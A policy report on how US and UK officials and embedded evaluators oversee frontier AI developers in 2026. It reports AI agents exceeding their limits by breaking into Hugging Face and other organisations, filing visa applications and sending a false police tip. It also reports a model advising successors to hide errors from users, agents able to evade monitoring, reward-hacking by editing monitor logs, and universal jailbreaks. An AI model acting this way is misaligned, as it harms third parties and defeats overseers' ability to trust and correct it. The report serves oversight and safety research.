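On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, notes that Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows auditors and board committees well. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is also to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators.

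The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from that date, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers to assess cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

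The Force's first action came before that meeting, when its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the warning followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. No federal law on frontier AI sets a deadline for notification, so the warning is less definite than New York's law, which will require notification within 72 hours. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

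Clayton has described what he wants from the companies in more detail than anyone else in the administration. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him saying that dialogue should be "candid and comprehensive", so that the government knows about each step without holding developers back. In the same interview he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it happening again.

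A bank supervisor might give the same instruction, but could back it with a power to issue orders. Clayton's Force has no such power of its own over developers. Clayton seems to recognise this, because the Force is considering whether to make incident reporting mandatory.

### The targets for December and January

On 3 December, members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for parts of the accord. The White House listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The table is based on Reuters' report of the White House statement.

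| Due | What the companies said they would do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Whether there is an auditor, if the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways | Whether the company made an announcement |
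| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company discloses this |

These targets are partly like rules. It is easy to check whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but no law penalises a company that hires one late, and the board meeting is only an aim.

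The targets also cover only whether an auditor and a set of standards exist, and leave their quality to the company. A developer could meet all four with an inexperienced auditor and undemanding standards. The dates are also in an odd order, because auditors should be in place a month before the companies have to settle their minimum standards. The auditors may therefore start work without firm standards to audit against, and a board committee that meets in January may have little to review.

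The accord could produce audits a year before Illinois starts requiring them in 2028, but it lacks the Illinois bill's detailed requirements on access and publication. Crowell & Moring and Baker Botts both describe the accord as specifying only that the auditor be independent.

Even so, the dates make it harder for a company to say, as it could in October, that it is still working out what the accord means. From 1 January, officials and journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that has no answer will stand out. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

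The targets also have an indirect legal effect. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and California's SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A signatory can therefore miss a target without breaking the law, but may break the law by falsely claiming to have met it. The targets would become rules only if someone with legal authority attached a consequence to missing them. So far the companies have agreed to deadlines, but the government has not said what happens if a company misses one.

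### Testing by agreement

In a second form of dialogue, government testers try to make a model do something dangerous, or try to break its safeguards, and tell the developer what they found.

In the United States, the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), issued on 2 June 2026, set out a voluntary review of models before release. It gave several agencies 60 days to design the review and told them to develop a classified method for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

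The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. If the partners then have exclusive access for another month, the government could start testing two months before public release. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

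The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing models before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department and also gets access by agreement with each developer.

| | Access | When | Publication | Power to delay a release |
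|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review under the June order | Covered models that the developer chooses to share | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified tests, with nondisclosure terms for access | None |
| CAISI | Models and, in some cases, safeguards, by agreement | Before and after release | Some evaluation reports, within the limits of its agreements | None |
| AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards, by agreement | Before and after release | Scores and general accounts of weaknesses, usually without details that would help attackers | None |

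The British institute's reports can be specific. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes the institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

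More often, the public learns what government testers found from a document that the developer wrote. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, reports that CAISI agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may well think so, but a company is unlikely to quote a tester's least favorable comments. Giving both institutes the right to publish their own short statements on each model, after removing anything useful to attackers, would fix this with little downside.

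### Weaknesses that developers fixed after government tests

In September 2025, OpenAI said that American testers at CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It said that the flaws, combined with another attack, could have let an outsider take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. They were partly ordinary software flaws, so it was fairly clear how to fix them well.

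Safeguards against misuse are harder to repair. It took experts six hours to develop the British institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request the institute tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but Yellow reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the fix. A supervisor with legal powers could have made OpenAI wait until somebody had checked the fix, but the institute could only report that it had been unable to do so.

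OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing before launch. According to OpenAI's safety report, as summarised by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a safeguard against it and tests again. It fixed the reported jailbreaks and then released the model, although the institute expected that more testing would find similar methods.

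That release may have been reasonable. OpenAI argues that the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders gain from having it early. But the company made this judgement alone. The testers could get safeguards changed by reporting specific failures, but they had no say over whether a repeated pattern of failures was a reason to delay the release.

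Testers also sometimes know things about a model that its developer doesn't. OpenAI says the British institute told it on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. A developer that stopped sharing its models would lose this kind of information as well, which is one reason to expect cooperation to last.

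### How export controls took Fable 5 off the market

Ten days after the June order ruled out a licensing requirement, the government showed that it could stop a model by other means. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

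On 12 June the government applied export controls to both models. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, and these also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It also said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad jailbreak, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

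The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested the old safeguards and the new ones. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

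In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the government's testers, provide computing power, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continued existing work. The rest is formally voluntary, but Anthropic probably did not promise it entirely freely, because officials let the company resume business the same day.

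The government got stronger safeguards and more access within three weeks, faster than the European Commission could have expected under its formal procedure. But it is hard to tell whether the government was right to act, because the most detailed account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which is not neutral, and there is no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government restricts a model. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If officials had used such a score in June, other developers would at least know what to expect.

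### Contracts, publicity and the threat of a law

Export controls are the most forceful tool officials have without an AI statute. Contracts are a more routine one. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* recounts how Anthropic later clashed with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth over its attempts to control military uses of its models. The dispute led the Pentagon to stop using the models and resulted in several lawsuits. Other developers presumably noticed, but the lesson they drew may have been about military use rather than safety.

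Contracts give governments limited leverage over the largest companies. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year expects a new model to raise that revenue by 10%. A 30-day delay would cost it about $164 million in sales, nearly the full value of a $200 million contract. If revenue doubled while the contract stayed the same, the delay would cost far more than the contract was worth. A fixed contract therefore matters less to a company as it grows, although losing one might also alarm private customers.

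Publicity may have more effect while developers are trying to raise money. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A bad report from a government tester in the weeks before such an offering could cost the developer a lot of money. This pressure works only if the tester can publish its findings, and it gives developers a reason to be careful about what information they give the tester.

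Governments can also influence developers more gently by offering technical help. Intelligence agencies know about attackers that a company has never encountered, and the June order lets officials share their classified assessments with developers. It also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies work together to find and fix software flaws. Developers that take part share their own information and get useful information in return.

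The prospect of legislation is probably the main reason to keep a voluntary promise that has become inconvenient. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the accord's principles. Companies that carry out the accord well can argue that such a law is unnecessary, or at least that it should copy what they already do. Trump's repeated rejection of sweeping legislation weakens the threat of a law, though the November elections may have strengthened it. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the companies' recent conduct.

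### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Unlike Clayton's Force and CAISI, the FTC can get information from the companies without their agreement. It is investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters the day after the companies signed the accord. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

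The investigation applies a broad legal principle that long predates modern AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company could violate the deception test if it advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own staff reported otherwise. An agent that broke into other people's systems might raise a question of unfairness if consumers were harmed.

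These tests fit frontier AI only in part. They barely cover a dangerous model that a company uses internally and has not disclosed. Investigations also focus mostly on past conduct and can take years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of these provisions, but it can seek an order, and then penalties if the company violates it. An order could be demanding, and might require outside assessments for many years, but it would bind only the company that had broken the law.

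The investigation may also make the voluntary dialogue less candid. Ferguson leads the FTC and is a vice chair of the Force, which wants companies to speak openly. Any competent lawyer would tell a developer to assume that what it says to the Force could reach the investigators. Clayton could reduce this fear by agreeing with Ferguson on what the Force may pass on and publishing the terms. Full immunity for what companies tell the Force would go too far, since a company could then protect itself by disclosing its wrongdoing there.

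### Speed and candour against the freedom to withdraw

The main advantage of working by agreement is speed. The companies' first deadlines fall 93 days after they signed the accord, while Illinois will not require an audit until about a year and a half after enacting its law. Officials can also change their requests as soon as they learn something new. Testing by agreement need not delay a harmless model, because the developer controls the release date.

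It is harder to show that voluntary dialogue makes companies more candid. In principle, a company should say more to officials who can't fine it, and the repeated testing of GPT-5.6 suggests that some developers do let testers see serious weaknesses. However, in its first message to the industry, the Force warned about late notification, so the voluntary arrangements had evidently not produced prompt reports. Binding duties didn't ensure prompt reporting in Europe either, where the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

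One objection to a voluntary accord is that companies can stop honoring it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made the promise hard to keep, and nothing prevents a signatory from withdrawing from the accord. A signatory could also cooperate less without announcing it, by giving testers an earlier version of the model, shortening their access from three weeks to three days, or no longer assigning staff to answer their questions. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. Companies that never signed have made no such commitments, and Baker Botts notes that the controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry.

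Governments can also withdraw or change policy. Biden's reporting plans ended under his successor, and a new president could abandon the accord just as easily.

Companies have their own reason to dislike informal supervision, as Anthropic's experience in June shows. According to Hindustan Times, some officials wanted a settlement to include an admission that Anthropic could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better. The company had been arguing with the administration for months over other matters, and outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the decision. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A statute with published criteria would let a company challenge unequal treatment more easily. Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally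 to all frontier developers.

Britain has been closer to legislating than the United States, at least in its stated plans. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

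A comprehensive bill would cover much more than frontier developers and would probably take years to pass and implement. A short bill could give the AI Security Institute the right to test any frontier model for a minimum number of days before release and to publish its conclusion. Leading developers already allow most of this, so the bill would change little for them at present and would matter mainly if one of them wanted to stop. The institute's staff might lose some goodwill by gaining legal powers, but American bank examiners have had such powers for decades, and bankers still tell them things in private that the banks would never publish.

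## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

British and American government testers examine models that a developer has chosen to share, usually close to release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators in at an earlier stage. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records or staff. In September Amodei promised such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same there.

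On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, the research labs Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

### Why testing before release was not enough

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the testers could see little of the company itself. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the model remotely, read the model's unedited reasoning and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

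Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough:

- A model can do serious damage inside the company before anyone releases it, for instance by running without authorisation or by tampering with its successor.
- Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. An outsider can't check that by sending the model questions.
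- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, for example, that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. Training records are the obvious place to look for such notes, and a tester with access only to the finished model might never have found them.

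Apollo also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but having evaluators inside OpenAI might not have been enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its wider significance until a July audit.

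Evaluators also can't yet say how far most test results generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Access to the company lets evaluators study more of the settings in which people use the model, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

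### Testing a developer's claims one at a time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, evaluators try to verify or refute each safety claim a developer makes and publish the result. Much of the proposal comes from auditing in other industries. The process resembles the review of a safety case, except that the reviewer can examine the evidence directly instead of relying on what the developer selects.

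Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, which occurs when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. To make this testable, it asks a narrower question: does a model ever try to subvert the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors? Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

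1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while staff used it inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

The following example of the claim about training uses invented numbers. A developer trains a model on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. A monitor checks the model's attempts for cheating. The evaluator and the developer agree in advance that the claim is refuted if, on any problem, attempts that disabled or misled the monitor earned a higher average reward than honest attempts.

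The evaluator then needs records from inside the training run. Apollo Research lists saved versions of the model from different stages, records of its attempts, the training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's responses to warning signs. For example, the evaluator might find that the model edited the monitor's log in 50 of 10,000 attempts at one task, and that those attempts received an average reward of 0.9, while the rest received 0.6. Training was therefore rewarding the edits, and the claim is false, even if the finished model passes every test. The evaluator could then check later versions of the model to see whether the behavior spread, and ask staff whether anyone noticed it and whether the company fixed the task.

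Supporting the claim is much harder than refuting it. If the evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and finds no subversion, the rule of thumb used earlier for safety cases gives about 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. But this assumes that the evaluator catches every case. To check, the evaluator could plant 50 doctored records among the real ones. If the evaluator's search turns up only 40 of them, it catches about 80% of cases, and the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or one in 800. A run of ten million attempts could then include as many as 12,500 that involve subversion.

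Sampling alone therefore can't establish the claim. The evaluator would also focus on the later stages of training, when a rewarded habit should be more common, and check the reward code for loopholes the model hadn't found yet.

A general way to check a test is to plant known cases and see whether it catches them. For alignment assessments, Redwood Research describes deliberately building misbehaving models for this purpose. Researchers can also check whether the real model is capable of fooling the tests. Redwood argues that current work of either kind doesn't strongly support the tests' reliability, so an honest evaluator will often have to report that a claim is neither refuted nor well supported.

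A method based on claims can also miss a danger that no claim covers. METR's own proposals are broader. In July it set out how outsiders could investigate an AI system's tendencies after an incident, and in October it proposed an assessment of the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Such an assessment would be more likely to find something unexpected, but it would take longer and require the company to reveal more.

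### The two arrangements compared

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and the French technology site Clubic give further details.

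OpenAI's terms differ for each organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains Apollo's terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the magazine Mother Jones describe the terms for all four organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; in many cases OpenAI approves each team member |
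| Duration | Ongoing, according to the September pledge | Four months for Apollo; OpenAI calls the whole programme a first phase |
| Systems and records | Company computers and internal tools, roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Apollo: relevant code, data, training results and saved versions of models. METR: records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: approved models and safety documents. Goodfire: models' internal workings |
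| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, and material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
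| Publication and redaction | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories; METR can publicly dispute them | Apollo: two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire: reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |
| Payment | None to METR, by its stated policy, though developers give it free access to models | The same for METR; less clear for the others |
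| Power to require change | None | None |

### OpenAI's terms and the September promise

Critics said within days that OpenAI had promised more than this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would deter most people with something awkward to report.

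Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. In the invented example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers knew about the edited logs and let training continue. If no document shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't tell readers what the managers did. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

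In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as support for the White House accord, which calls for much less, and didn't mention the September promise. He also thinks Goodfire's task closely resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had already fired him, so he isn't neutral, but few people know better what access outsiders need.

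OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

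The critics are right that an employee who can't read internal messages and may speak only to approved colleagues doesn't have the ordinary access that was promised. The terms could still be good enough for the work, because Apollo can see rewards, reasoning and saved versions of models, which are the main evidence for whether training encouraged subversion. The restrictions are a bigger obstacle to finding out what people did, such as who saw a warning sign and how they responded.

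### How much Anthropic can still withhold

Anthropic's terms are more generous, though it didn't offer all of them at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

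Each of Anthropic's exclusions has an ordinary justification but could limit what METR learns. Customers expect privacy, but protecting it will make it harder for METR to learn how models behave when customers use them. Legal privilege protects advice from lawyers, but lawyers often run the internal inquiry after an incident, and a company could keep much of the record from METR by routing discussion through them.

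The exclusion of model architecture matters most for safety because architecture could determine whether a model reasons in readable text or in internal signals nobody can read, and Apollo's claim about detecting subversive reasoning depends on which it does. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may later work for a competitor. It says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, so Anthropic decides when METR needs to know them.

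Anthropic's right to redact is narrower than OpenAI's past practice, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The categories of information that Anthropic may redact could still cover a lot, because information about computing power or training can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If METR wrote "We disagree with this redaction", readers would know about the dispute but couldn't judge it. A third party, such as a retired judge or a government tester with suitable clearance, could read the passage and rule on the redaction.

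Measures against leaks also prevent comparisons between companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell one of them that its rival monitors agents far better, much as bank supervisors compare banks. But if its teams are kept strictly separate, perhaps nobody at METR knows enough to do so.

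METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. David Sacks has made a similar complaint.

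METR's funding is less of a concern. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It could therefore survive financially without Anthropic's goodwill, but it would lose access to much of what it studies.

Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic agrees that the government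 or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

Six people also can't read very much. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that the six would spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. The New York Fed's teams for large banks were about twice that size and had decades of established methods to follow. METR could manage the workload by choosing one or two subjects each quarter and saying which ones it left out.

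### Assessments published so far

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its pilot review of a report on sabotage by AI models, METR read the unredacted text and a draft internal review by Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. This access let METR check Anthropic's reasoning, but it had to rely heavily on what the company chose to provide. METR warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

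METR's review of the February 2026 risk report was more critical. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how people used its models and treated the results as evidence about the risk from AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and Anthropic's framing, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. The auditors Illinois will require check only whether a company followed its own framework, so they might never make these criticisms.

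The reviews' clearest effect has been on METR's own rights. The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, gave the companies no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, and its October terms at Anthropic go further. Examples of Anthropic delaying a release or changing a safeguard because of a METR review are harder to find. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has also published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, but it has the lowest level of access and so needs approval to publish.

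For three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to look for flaws in the system that monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

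The public saw little of that exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts of it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted material. In November, Apollo negotiated better terms that allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

### What public supervisors have that these evaluators lack

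Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators have no legal right to records and can't order a company to correct a problem. METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months. An evaluator who finds that a model's monitoring has failed can only tell the staff, publish the finding or threaten to leave.

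Regulators could use evaluators' published technical findings to enforce the law, which evaluators have no authority to do themselves. For example, if METR reported that Anthropic had skipped a test required by the framework it published for California, the state's Attorney General could investigate and seek a penalty under SB 53. The European Commission could use the same report to demand documents.

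For this to work well, evaluators would have to be free to give regulators the confidential evidence behind a finding. SB 53's whistleblower protections might not cover an outsider under contract with the developer. A legislature could prohibit contracts that prevent evaluators from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of law to the authorities. This would be a small change, and companies that already promise independent evaluation would have trouble justifying opposition to it.

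### A contract with the power to stop work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps towards outside control. A developer would first publish who can stop its work, who made each important decision, and how long it takes to build a system compared with checking it. It could then agree to a contract that gives an outsider the authority to stop work and requires someone to sign off on the decision. Finally, a law would make the arrangement permanent. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding only later.

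For now they ask only for publication, which one company can begin alone, and they acknowledge that this is only a start. They call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A developer can slow its own work but not its rivals', and its investors are counting on speed.

A contract would also need a penalty for ignoring the stop. The developer in an earlier example loses $164 million in sales for each 30-day delay to a new model. If the only penalty for breaking the contract were embarrassment, it might well go ahead with the release. If it had instead deposited $500 million with a neutral third party and would forfeit the money for ignoring a stop, it would do better, on sales alone, to obey any stop shorter than about 91 days.

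The evaluator also needs protection. If the developer could sue over a mistaken stop, METR's $71 million would cover only 13 days of lost sales, and no sensible evaluator would take the risk. The contract could protect the evaluator from liability for stops made in good faith and allow stops only under stated conditions, such as a monitoring failure or a refusal to hand over agreed records. It should also require long notice before either side can cancel, so that the developer cannot respond to an unwelcome stop by immediately ending the contract.

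## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, when and by what route

Clayton's task force and the European Commission both complained in autumn 2026 that they had heard about AI incidents late. In these incidents, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, reached real systems outside their tests. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and in October that its models had submitted visa applications to the US State Department.

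The table also includes two related Anthropic cases, a fourth breach and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected body knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected it itself; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
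| Medicare portal | June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | The week before 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic's choice, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | By 9 October | Anthropic's choice, then the press |
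| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | By 9 October | Anthropic's choice, then the press |

Where only the month is known, the delays below are ranges.

| Incident | From the event until the developer knew | From then until it told the affected body | From the event until the public knew the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
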